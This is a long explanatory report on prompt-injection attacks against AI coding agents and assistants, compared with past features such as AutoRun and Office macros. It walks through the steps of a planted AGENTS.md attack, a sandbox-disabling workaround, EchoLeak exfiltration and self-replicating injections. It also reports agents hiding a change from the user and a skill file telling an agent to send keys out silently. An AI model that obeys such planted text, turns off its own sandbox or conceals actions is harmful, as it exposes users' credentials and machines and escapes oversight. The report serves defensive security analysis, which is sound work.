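Researchers have published many demonstrations of attacks on AI agents, but few attacks on real personal computers are well documented. In August 2025, malware used coding agents on developers' machines to search for passwords and keys. In October 2026, a security company reported that a coding agent on a customer's computer had tried to install malware, following instructions in a text file. The company's software blocked the installation, so the attack did no known damage. Of these attacks, it is the most similar to the AutoRun worms, because the agent followed instructions in a stranger's file, and it was built to follow files of that kind.

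### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, begins with an alert from the company's monitoring software. A coding agent was about to install function-color, a package (ready-made code that programmers add to their own software) known to be malicious. The package came from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. npm has since removed it. The agent was following instructions in a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder.

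An AGENTS.md file normally belongs to a software project and tells agents what they cannot work out from the code, such as how to run the tests or which older functions to avoid (van der Lee, 2026, *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow*). The coding tools Codex and Cursor both read it. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read it in folders without a CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file. Claude Code looks in the folder where it starts and in every folder above that one, so an AGENTS.md in Downloads also affects sessions in its subfolders (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*).

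The planted file was 13 kilobytes long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it asked the agent to set up some tools before starting the user's task. When Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, ran the file on a test machine, the attack went as follows:

1. The user starts Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task.
2. Codex reads AGENTS.md before it begins.
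3. It follows the file and adds an entry to its own settings, naming a helper program to start whenever Codex runs.
4. The command in that entry installs the malicious package.
5. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions run the command too, whichever folder they start in.

Forever's software intervened on the customer's computer before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. When the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's test page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked first (Marc David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026). An automatic download is a plausible route, but there is no evidence that the attacker used it.

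It is also unclear what the package would have done. Marc David notes that the criminals behind function-color aimed their malware at Windows, but the planted file started the installation with a tool found only on Macs.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* had demonstrated a similar attack in April 2026, although Forever describes this one as previously undocumented by the industry. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a compromised code library wrote its own AGENTS.md, which got Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. Forever's contribution was to find a hostile AGENTS.md on a customer's machine and to show that a web page could deliver one.

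### How often the agents complied

Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package once. Disguising the command seems to have mattered, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

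Codex normally works in a sandbox, which blocked the download, so it started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and permission prompts turned off. Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote this option itself, but in Marc David's account the planted file contained an instruction to use it. The difference matters because a model that turns off its own sandbox to finish a task could do so without an attacker.

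For Claude Code, the researchers used a different file and a different request. They wrote their own CLAUDE.md, in which they asked the agent to change the address where it sends its requests, and it complied in about half of the attempts. They described the new address as a company's internal gateway, but it led to a server they controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, which let the researchers use the account. Their server could also answer in place of Anthropic's model and send the agent commands to run. In about a fifth of the attempts, the researchers ran code within the same session.

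The two rates therefore don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other, although Weizman and Samet found Claude Code much harder to fool. It is also unclear what stopped the other half of the attempts. Cornelißen credits Claude Code's permission prompt, but Markovic reports that the agent also often refuses such changes by itself.

Both rates apply only after someone has started an agent in the wrong folder. As Markovic notes, Codex also ignores instruction files in folders that the user has not approved, but earlier work in Downloads counts as approval. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Antunovic's post for a security company's blog, describes a February 2026 report that criticised Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for remembering this approval in every later session. All three companies closed the report without a fix. Lasting approval is reasonable for a project that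 only the user and colleagues change, but it suits Downloads badly because the browser keeps adding files from strangers.

### How many people start agents there

According to Forever's figures, about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. People do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there on customers' machines. About a quarter of all agent sessions opened a real browser, so an agent could visit the page that plants the AGENTS.md file while nobody was watching.

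These figures show that the habit exists, but not how common it is. Forever's customers are companies, and a company presumably counts if a single employee has started an agent in Downloads. Without the total number of sessions, the 1,300 can't be converted into a rate. Forever also says in its summary for managers that half of the companies it measured had employees using coding agents at all. If that and the Downloads figure are both right, nearly every company that used agents had somebody using one in Downloads. That is possible in large companies, but one statement may be a loose version of the other.

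OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, according to VPNLab. Both already advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever says there is nothing for either company to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as intended.

Forever has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring software, and its page includes a form for requesting a sales demonstration. The conclusion is also too strong, because Codex's maker could stop it from ever treating Downloads as a trusted folder, much as Microsoft disabled AutoRun on USB drives but kept it for CDs. BleepingComputer's test supports Forever's claim about browsers, but nobody outside the company has checked the success rates it reports.

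### AGENTS.md and autorun.inf

| | autorun.inf on a USB drive | AGENTS.md in Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Start an installer without hunting for it | Tell an agent how a project works |
| Contents | A few fixed commands | Ordinary sentences |
| Where the software looks | The top folder of the drive | The folder where the agent starts, and for some agents the folders above |
| What the user does | Plugs in the drive, or also opens it, depending on the version of Windows | Starts an agent in the folder and gives it a task |
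| How a hostile copy arrives | A worm on another computer writes it | Unknown in the real case, though a web page can save one |
| What happens next | Windows runs or offers the named program | The agent may comply or refuse |
| Lasting effect | The worm stays on the computer | Changed settings affect later sessions |
| Further spread | The worm copies itself to other drives | None in this case |

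AutoRun and AGENTS.md became dangerous in much the same way. Windows could reasonably follow instructions on a factory-pressed CD, but following them became unsafe on drives that any computer could write to. Similarly, an agent can reasonably follow an AGENTS.md file in a project that its user has checked, but it is unsafe to follow one in the Downloads folder, because any website can write files there.

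Both files also hid the important lines among a lot of other text. The random data in Conficker's autorun.inf was meant to confuse antivirus programs. The model reads all of AGENTS.md, so the sensible engineering advice around the request to install a package made that request look like one more routine step.

Operating systems prompt the user for approval before running a program from the internet, but Markovic notes that this does not cover a plain text file. AutoRun worms had to put a program on the drive, which an antivirus scanner could look for. The planted AGENTS.md contained no program, and the agent fetched one later.

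The main advantage of an agent over AutoRun is that the model sometimes refuses to follow instructions in a file, whereas Windows ran programs from a drive without checking whether doing so made sense. Developers can train the model to refuse more often without removing the feature, but attackers can keep rewording the file until the model complies.

The two differ enormously in scale. Conficker infected millions of computers, whereas the AGENTS.md attack has one known target, and Forever stopped it.

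The makers of AI agents also defend their products with arguments like those made for earlier software. Shostack had explained that Microsoft did not call its AutoRun change a security update because AutoRun was a deliberate feature. When NVIDIA reported its AGENTS.md attack, OpenAI replied that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised library, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. That is a fair answer to NVIDIA's demonstration, in which hostile code was already running on the machine, but it does not apply to Forever's, in which a web page supplied only text.

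Another demonstration resembles an infected USB drive even more closely. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold Security, a research company, built a project folder that could make several agents run an attacker's commands. The attack worked if the whole folder arrived in a ZIP file, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. It did not work if someone fetched the project from its online address in the usual way, because that left out the hostile settings. Claude Code, Cursor and an agent called Goose had patches by the time Manifold published, though a second method still worked against Claude Code. Codex and three other agents were still vulnerable.

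### Malware that used the agents it found

On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a tool for building software that programmers install from npm. The altered versions remained available for about five hours. Anyone who installed one also ran the attackers' code, which checked the computer for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's agent, Q. The code started any agent it found with permission prompts turned off and instructed it to list files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. Because the code instructed the agent directly, the attackers did not need to trick the agent with a planted document.

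The malware then published what it had collected to the victims' own accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed passwords, counted more than 2,000 different passwords and keys. Some of the agents refused to help. The malware also stole credentials by ordinary means, so the total does not show how much the agents contributed.

This attack caused real losses, but it was not prompt injection, because the attackers' program already had the user's authority and instructed the agent directly. Like PowerShell, the agent saved the intruder some work but granted no new permissions. A request in English can also cover kinds of files that its author did not think to list.

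### Hostile files for agents

Other evidence comes from files that people have sent to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware. Some of these are skill files, which contain instructions that an agent follows to do a particular kind of task. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) reports a steady rise since the beginning of the year in skill files with risky or malicious instructions. One such file contained instructions to send the user's keys to an outside address as "maintenance" and not to mention it to the user. After nearly two months, no antivirus program had flagged the file.

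VirusTotal also received a settings file from a supposed coding challenge. When somebody opened the project, the file could download and run an attacker's program. Google has linked the file to a known group of attackers, and the attack resembles North Korean campaigns that lure programmers with technical tests. An ordinary code editor would also have read the file, so the attack did not require an AI agent and has as much in common with AutoOpen as with prompt injection.

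Two more settings files sent Claude Code's requests to outside servers, the same kind of change that Forever tested months later. The services that run those servers accept payment, so some people may have installed the files on purpose to get cheaper access. The number of submissions to VirusTotal also doesn't show how many victims there were, because researchers submit their own experiments. The number of hostile skill files would probably grow with the total number of skills even if attackers' interest stayed the same.

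Agents on company computers have also installed strangers' code when nobody was attacking them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 llms.txt and similar files, which websites publish to help AI systems use their sites. On 120 sites, the file mentioned a package or web address that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and published harmless packages under them, which contacted the researchers' server when they ran.

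Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had run one of the packages. A few dozen responses followed, from other large companies and from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started them, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. A criminal who had registered the names first could have run malware on the same machines. The study caused no harm, but unlike a laboratory test, it involved real employees' agents doing ordinary work.

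### Demonstrations against other assistants

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's e-mail and documents. Aim Security, the company that discovered it, published the details in June 2025. It worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with confidential documents.
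3. Following the instructions, Copilot puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click anything, whereas BubbleBoy's victims in 1999 at least had to open or preview a message. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. It fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, so nobody had to install an update. The attack could make Copilot leak information but not take over the computer.

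Microsoft published its own demonstration, AutoJack, in June 2026. In July, a flaw became known in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate the user's browser. People are often already logged in to their mail, bank and shopping accounts in the browser, so an agent there can use those accounts without knowing the passwords.

A demonstration covered by The Hacker News (2026) in July needed only a README file that recommended running a particular script as a security check. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, the agent read the recommendation and ran the script, which started the attacker's program. Claude Code warns users about trusting folders that contain certain settings files, but the README set off no warning because it is ordinary text. Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks through settings files, but none covered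 this method.

### Prompt injection on the public web

Two studies in 2026 searched the web for hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion addresses from a public archive of web pages collected in October 2025. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to roughly 15,300.

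Few of these injections look like attempts to break into a computer. The most common was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. In the web archive, the site's own operator wrote 81% of the injections, and visitors wrote less than 2%, in comments and similar contributions. 54 templates made up 95% of the collection, so most authors were copying one another or repeating one instruction across a site.

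Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models followed the hidden instruction in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rate among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was about 1% or less when the page kept its structure, which helps a model recognise hidden text.

These rates are far below the 90% that Forever reported for Codex, but the tests differ in two ways. The agent is supposed to obey AGENTS.md, whereas a web page is only material to summarise. The web injections were also crude. Nearly all openly told the model to abandon its task, while the planted AGENTS.md presented its request as part of the task.

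The search method was more likely to find crude injections. It looked for about 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and would probably have missed a text written like the planted AGENTS.md. It also could not cover private e-mail or shared documents, where an attacker could target one person. The study therefore shows that clumsy injections are rare and seldom work, but provides little evidence about careful ones.

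Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were. It expected the number and quality of attacks to increase.

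### Whether a prompt has spread by itself

Nobody had publicly documented a prompt injection that spread by itself among real users' agents by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which announced on 25 September that it had found self-replicating injections in simulations. Its discovery came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses and train its models against them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest example:

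1. A user asks an assistant to answer an e-mail from a fitness trainer's office.
2. The e-mail contains hidden text, which tells the assistant to reply in Spanish and to quote the entire message at the end.
3. The assistant does both, so its reply contains the hidden text.
4. If the recipient's assistant answers in the same way, the text travels on.

The example only changed the language, much as McNamara's 1994 demonstration virus only displayed message boxes. In another simulation, a false system warning in a dataset led the model to delete the report it was writing and copy the attack into a file. OpenAI found the e-mail and file attacks with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, but a third attack, which spread through the workplace chat program Slack, succeeded against the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulated tools (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating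 Prompt Injections*).

Several real events resemble a self-spreading prompt without being one. A post on CoderLegion, a site for programmers, describes a worm that spread through infected packages and added a command to Claude Code's settings so that its code ran again at the start of each session. This worm was an ordinary program and did not need a model to follow its instructions. The worm in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, was a laboratory prototype. Outside the laboratory, 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a German programmers' wiki in 2026, but no attacker had written those notes.

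A prompt would keep spreading only if each agent it took over passed it to more than one new agent on average. The Concept virus easily met the equivalent condition because almost everyone who received a Word document opened it in Word. A prompt sent by e-mail can spread only through recipients whose agents read their mail, follow the prompt and send replies without asking them first.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, shows why this average can mislead when calculated separately for each kind of agent. Suppose each compromised agent with broad network access compromises an average of 0.75 other connected agents and 0.40 more isolated ones, while each compromised isolated agent compromises an average of 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 connected ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because 0.75 and 0.45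 are both below one. But the groups reinfect each other, so the number of compromised agents eventually grows by about 9% each round. Matsuoka invented these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

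## How long defaults took to change, and why

Vendors usually offered an optional protection within about a year of a feature's first public abuse, and sometimes within days. Changing the default took between 11 weeks and 27 years. The table shows the time since the first public abuse in brackets.

| Feature | Shipped | First public abuse | First optional protection | Default change | Measured effect |
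|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word macros | 1989 | Summer 1995 | September 1995 (weeks) | July 2022 (27 years) | Macro campaigns down about 66%, mostly before the block |
| Mail sent through Outlook by other programs | By 1999 | March 1999 | June 2000 (15 months) | 2001 (2 years) | No figures |
| Scripts attached to Outlook messages | 1998 | May 2000 | June 2000 (5 weeks) | 2001 (1 year) | No figures |
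| VBScript files opened in Windows | 1998 | May 2000 | May 2000 (days) | Planned for about 2027 (27 years) | Not yet possible |
| ActiveX controls offered by web pages | 1996 | Unclear | Unclear | August 2004 | No figures |
| ActiveX controls in Office documents | 1997 | September 2021 | Unclear | October 2024 (3 years) | No figures |
| AutoRun on USB drives | 1995 | 2008 | By January 2009 (about a year) | February 2011 (3 years) | Infections down 62% to 82% on updated computers |
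| JavaScript in PDFs | By 2008 | 2008 | By February 2009 (about a year) | None (18 years so far) | Not yet possible |
| Launch action in PDFs | By 2010 | April 2010 | April 2010 (a week earlier) | June 2010 (11 weeks) | No figures |
| Java applets | 1995 | Spring 2012 | By January 2013 (under a year) | January 2013 (under a year) | No figures |
| AppleScript control of other applications | 1993 | Unclear | Unclear | September 2018 | No figures |
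| PowerShell script files | 2006 | None on a large scale | Not needed | Restrictive from the start | No figures |
| Scripts attached to OneNote pages | By 2023 | Early 2023 | Unclear | Spring 2023 (months) | No figures |
| Commands pasted into Windows | By 2024 | Early 2024 | By August 2025 (18 months) | None (almost 3 years so far) | Not yet possible |
| Commands pasted into Terminal on Macs | By 2025 | Late 2025 | None | March 2026 (under 4 months) | No figures |
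| Instruction files for coding agents | By April 2026 | October 2026 (one known target) | None | None (weeks so far) | Not yet possible |

Outlook's 2001 changes came with Outlook 2002. Microsoft told developers that this version's restrictions applied even to signed add-ins, unless a company put the add-ins on a list of trusted code.

For the nine features with both a dated first abuse and a completed default change, the median time between the two was about a year. This understates how long vendors took, because it leaves out defaults that have not changed yet. The defaults for VBScript files, JavaScript in PDFs and pasted commands on Windows have each gone more than two years without a change. Including them raises the median to between two and three years.

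### How the answer depends on the dates

For Office macros, the delay can be a few weeks or 33 years:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, summer 1995 | Optional fix, September 1995 | Weeks |
| Concept | Word 97 asks before running macros | About 18 months |
| Concept | Word 2000 blocks unsigned macros | About 4 years |
| Concept | Office XP does the same in every program, 2001 | About 6 years |
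| Return of malicious macros, January 2014 | Optional block for companies, 2016 | About 2 years |
| Return of malicious macros | Default block, July 2022 | 8½ years |
| Office 2007 makes macros easier to enable | Default block | 15 years |
| Concept | Default block | 27 years |
| Automatic macros shipped, 1989 | Default block | 33 years |

The 27-year figure is correct, but ordinary users had some protection before 2022. Word 2000 blocked unsigned macros by default, and when Office XP came out in 2001, Microsoft described the same setting as the default for all Office XP applications, including Excel. That default was stricter than the one in Office 2010, which, according to Microsoft's *Plan security settings for VBA macros for Office 2010*, showed the bar for enabling macros whether or not they were signed.

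Office let people run a stranger's macros with a click or two for 15 years, counting from 2007, when Microsoft itself loosened the default. There is a case for starting the count in 2014 instead, because macro malware had almost disappeared by then and Microsoft had little visible harm to respond to in the years before.

The delay for AutoRun has a similar range, depending on the starting date. Windows 95 introduced AutoRun more than 15 years before the default changed in February 2011. If Sony BMG's copy-protection discs count as the first abuse, the delay was over five years. It was about three years counting from 2008, when many kinds of malware began using USB drives, though some Chinese malware had used AutoRun earlier. People who bought Windows 7 in October 2009 waited less than two years. The date of the optional protection also depends on what counts, because Windows had long had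 a setting to turn AutoRun off that did not fully work. The table uses the date that setting was fixed.

### Customers who needed the feature

Macros, JavaScript in PDFs and VBScript have the three longest delays in the table, and all three run forms, installers or business systems that customers had already built. Adobe and Microsoft acted within months on features that few people would miss, such as a script attached to a OneNote page or a PDF's ability to start another program.

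Outlook's restrictions interfered with a good deal of legitimate work, yet Microsoft made them the default after about a year. It helped that Outlook could block scripts from strangers while a company's own logon scripts continued to run. Microsoft made a similar distinction with AutoRun by leaving it on for CDs, and Apple made one with pasted commands by not warning people who use Terminal regularly. The delay seems to depend less on how much work relies on a feature than on whether the vendor can block attacks without disrupting that work.

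Microsoft could have made such a distinction for macros much sooner. Windows began labelling downloaded files in 2004, and the optional macro block of 2016 already used the label. The label was imperfect, though, and some of the complaints before the reversal of July 2022 came from companies whose internal files Windows had treated as external.

This explanation can easily become circular, because it is tempting to take a long delay as a sign that many people needed the feature. Nobody published a count of how many customers relied on each feature before its default changed, so the evidence is mostly complaints.

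### Vulnerabilities and intended features

Microsoft repaired a fault in AutoRun faster than it changed the feature's default. US-CERT warned in January 2009 that the setting to turn AutoRun off did not work. Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability and was sending the repair to all affected computers five weeks later. The 2011 change to the default reached the same computers two years after the repair. Shostack would not call that change a security update because AutoRun itself worked as designed.

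Vendors also fixed other vulnerabilities in these cases quickly once they were public. Oracle patched Java three days after the official alert of January 2013, and Adobe patched Reader four days after Li described the attack of 2026. A vulnerability normally has a severity rating and a team responsible for fixing it, whereas changing a default is a product decision that customers can argue against if they dislike the new setting.

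A company is probably more willing to call something a vulnerability if fixing it will break nothing, so the label may partly be a result of how easy the fix is, and not only a cause of how soon it comes. Calling something a feature also doesn't always lead to delay. The launch action was a documented part of the PDF format, and Adobe turned it off in eleven weeks.

### Infection figures, outbreaks and updates

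Microsoft had unusually good figures on AutoRun worms and cited their rise when it announced the change for Windows 7. Good figures did not always lead to prompt action. By 2016 Microsoft knew that nearly all the Office threats it detected in business mail used macros, yet it took another six years to change the default. Apple added its warning about pasted commands without publishing any figures.

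Vendors moved faster after large outbreaks. Microsoft released the Outlook update five weeks after ILOVEYOU, and announced the Windows 7 change about three months after Conficker had infected millions of computers. Researchers' criticism of Recall led to a new default in 18 days, before the feature shipped. Rivals also had an effect. Apple and Mozilla restricted Java two days before Oracle did. But public pressure often brought an optional protection or a promise, and the default for existing customers changed later or not at all. No single outbreak preceded the macro block of 2022. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* described Microsoft's reason for acting then as unclear, and the company declined to comment.

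Changes to defaults reached people faster when vendors could update software remotely. In 1999, people got a safer default for Word only by buying the new version. In 2022, Microsoft could send the macro block to computers already in use, and Windows Central's *These 5 Microsoft Office apps will now have internet macros blocked* reported that Microsoft intended to include versions as old as Office 2013. Remote updates do not make vendors decide sooner. Microsoft had Windows Update throughout the 18 months when it offered the AutoRun change only as an optional download. Remote updates also make it easy to undo a change, as Microsoft did with the macro block and the App Installer links.

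### Who paid for the delay

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security tends to fail when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers from the failure. His first example was cash machines. In the United States, if a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

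Software customers, like the British cardholder, bore the losses when security failed. US government agencies spent thousands of hours recovering from ILOVEYOU, and Microsoft paid for none of that time. When Microsoft (2001) warned that a flaw let macros past Word's check, the same bulletin disclaimed liability for "any damages whatsoever". A stricter default, by contrast, would have meant support calls and angry customers for the vendor.

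Anderson also explained why companies release risky software. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and switching to another is expensive, so one product often ends up with most of the market. Companies therefore hurry to release their products and try to attract outside developers, whose programs bring in customers. Strict security makes those developers' work harder. Anderson called the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational in such markets.

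Buyers did little to push vendors toward safer defaults because they could not tell which programs were safer. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers at first offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company choosing an office program in the 1990s could check that its macros ran, but could not know how many infections each program's defaults would cause.

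Some of the harm also falls on strangers. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop those computers from attacking someone else's. AutoRun worms fit this pattern, since the 2011 update also reduced attacks on computers that already had protection. People deciding whether to install the earlier, optional update had little reason to consider that benefit to others.

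Anderson's argument explains why delays were common better than it explains why they differed. Microsoft presumably had much the same incentives for Outlook and VBScript, yet the default change took a year for Outlook and will have taken about 27 for VBScript. The Java plug-in is a better test. Google had few customers who depended on the plug-in and dropped it from Chrome three years before Oracle gave it up, as Anderson would have expected, although this is only one comparison.

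### The Trustworthy Computing memo

Anderson gave a talk on these ideas in December 2001. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo making Trustworthy Computing the company's highest priority. He wrote that when the choice was between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security", and that products should emphasise security "right out of the box". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) contains the full text.

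Microsoft has given different accounts of why Gates wrote the memo. A spokesman told Reuters, in *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002), that it was not a response to any particular incident. Ten years later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traced it to ILOVEYOU and to Code Red and Nimda, two worms of 2001. Gates mentioned the previous year's viruses, but most of his argument was commercial. Microsoft was about to ask customers to rely on .NET, its new platform for online services, and he thought they would refuse if they didn't trust it. In Anderson's terms, Microsoft expected its security failures to start costing it sales.

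Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging Microsoft by results, because progress towards trustworthiness is harder to measure than a list of features. Defaults are one such result, and Gates reported on them a year later in an e-mail to customers, reproduced in CRN's *Gates Memo*. He acknowledged that Microsoft had typically turned a feature on by default "if there was any possibility that a customer might want to use ...". Microsoft had since taken 8,500 Windows engineers off their normal work for ten weeks for security training and code review, and had spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002.

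Some of the examples Gates gave were older than the new policy. In the 2003 e-mail he listed macro blocking in Office XP, which went on sale in 2001, and in the original memo he praised changes made to Outlook in 2000. The Register found the Outlook example absurd, because Microsoft had made those changes only after years of public embarrassment.

Other defaults did follow the memo. Windows Server 2003 turned off several services that earlier versions had run, including Messenger and one for indexing files. In 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 stopped web pages from opening ActiveX installation dialogs, and PowerShell launched with restrictive defaults in 2006. But AutoRun didn't change until 2009, and Windows still runs VBScript files, even though Gates's list included turning VBScript off within Office XP. In Office 2007, Microsoft named "maintaining user productivity" as a security design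 principle and made macros easier to enable.

The memo therefore seems to have influenced new products like PowerShell more than old features like macros and VBScript, where choosing security still meant breaking something customers used.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require most commercial software that people install there to reach the market "with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to restore a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out.

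Manufacturers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum would be €5 billion. These fines move some of the cost of a bad default to the company that chose it. Anderson's American banks paid for the fraud itself, whereas manufacturers can be fined for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone suffers a loss. Consumer groups can also bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers.

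The law's reporting duties are already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and the duties also cover products already on the market.

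The duty to have secure defaults, by contrast, exempts products put on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the company substantially modifies them after that date. Software changes constantly, so the effect of this exemption depends largely on which updates count as substantial. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding advice on this question in July 2026. Microsoft plans to stop turning VBScript on by default around the 2027 cutoff, but the timing may be a coincidence, since it published that plan months before the Act became law.

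It is also unclear how strict "secure by default" will be. Christodorescu and colleagues define it as a configuration that is secure on delivery and becomes insecure only when the user changes it. By that definition, Office's default from 2007 to 2022 is a borderline case, because macros were off but a user could run them without changing any settings. Technical standards may settle such questions. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the first one appeared on 18 November and sets out general principles, and that more than 30 standards are in preparation. Later standards will cover particular kinds of product. Operating systems and browsers are on the Act's list of "important" products, which face stricter checks.

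The old distinction between vulnerabilities and features could also affect which changes companies must install automatically. The rule about automatic installation covers security updates, and Microsoft called its AutoRun change a "non-security" update. A company that described a similar change that way might argue that the rule didn't apply, but it would still have to explain why the original default was secure. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell users about serious risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which makes it harder to dismiss a problem because the feature works as designed.

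### What the table leaves out

Most features in the table are there because attackers abused them. Nobody has counted the automation features that never caused trouble, such as the macros in Lotus 1-2-3. Abuse would be the normal outcome if vendors had shipped only 20 such features since the mid-1990s, but rare if they had shipped 2,000. The table would look the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely attackers are to abuse a new feature.

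The selection probably also distorts the delays, because long delays attract articles and complaints, while a company that quietly changes a default after the first report may leave little trace. The true median could therefore be shorter than two to three years.

Ten of the 16 rows concern Microsoft products, and the two Outlook rows share a single update, so the rows are not independent tests. With so few cases and at least six possible explanations, several will fit the table reasonably well by chance. The comparison within AutoRun is more convincing than any pattern across the rows. Microsoft repaired the faulty off switch two years before it changed the default, even though the company, the computers and the worms were the same for both changes.

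## Which older protections work for agents that follow text

Several writers have compared AI agents with the computers of the 1990s, but they draw different lessons. *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 essay, compares the design of agents with that of Windows 95. Any program on Windows 95 could read or change any file, and Microsoft could not restrict this access without breaking thousands of older programs that relied on it. The company eventually moved its customers to a different system, Windows NT, which took until the 2000s. The essay argues that AI agents are insecure for the same reason, since people want them to be able to do almost anything.

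It also describes a difference that makes agents harder to secure. In 1995, computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's problem was getting everyone to switch to one. By contrast, nobody knows, even in principle, how to make a modern AI system secure by design.

*Agentic AI Security* (2026) goes further back, to the "real mode" of early Intel processors, in which any program could overwrite any part of memory, including the operating system's. Defenders looked for known patterns and suspicious changes, much as today's filters scan for hostile prompts. Later processors enforced a boundary between programs and the operating system, but language models still have no equivalent boundary.

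Other comparisons concern developers' habits. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reported from the Black Hat security conference that AI developers had forgotten many lessons of the previous 25 years. In Computer Weekly's *Is AI dragging security back to the 1990s?*, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security says that old vulnerabilities are resurfacing because bad practice is so common in generative AI. This diagnosis is more hopeful because developers can relearn good practice.

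*The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* (2026) instead compares agents with the early web. In 1998, PHP, a language for building websites, let visitors set a program's internal variables by default, and its developers took four years to change the default. The essay predicts that agent makers won't take security seriously until agents suffer a damaging worm, as happened with web servers in 2001.

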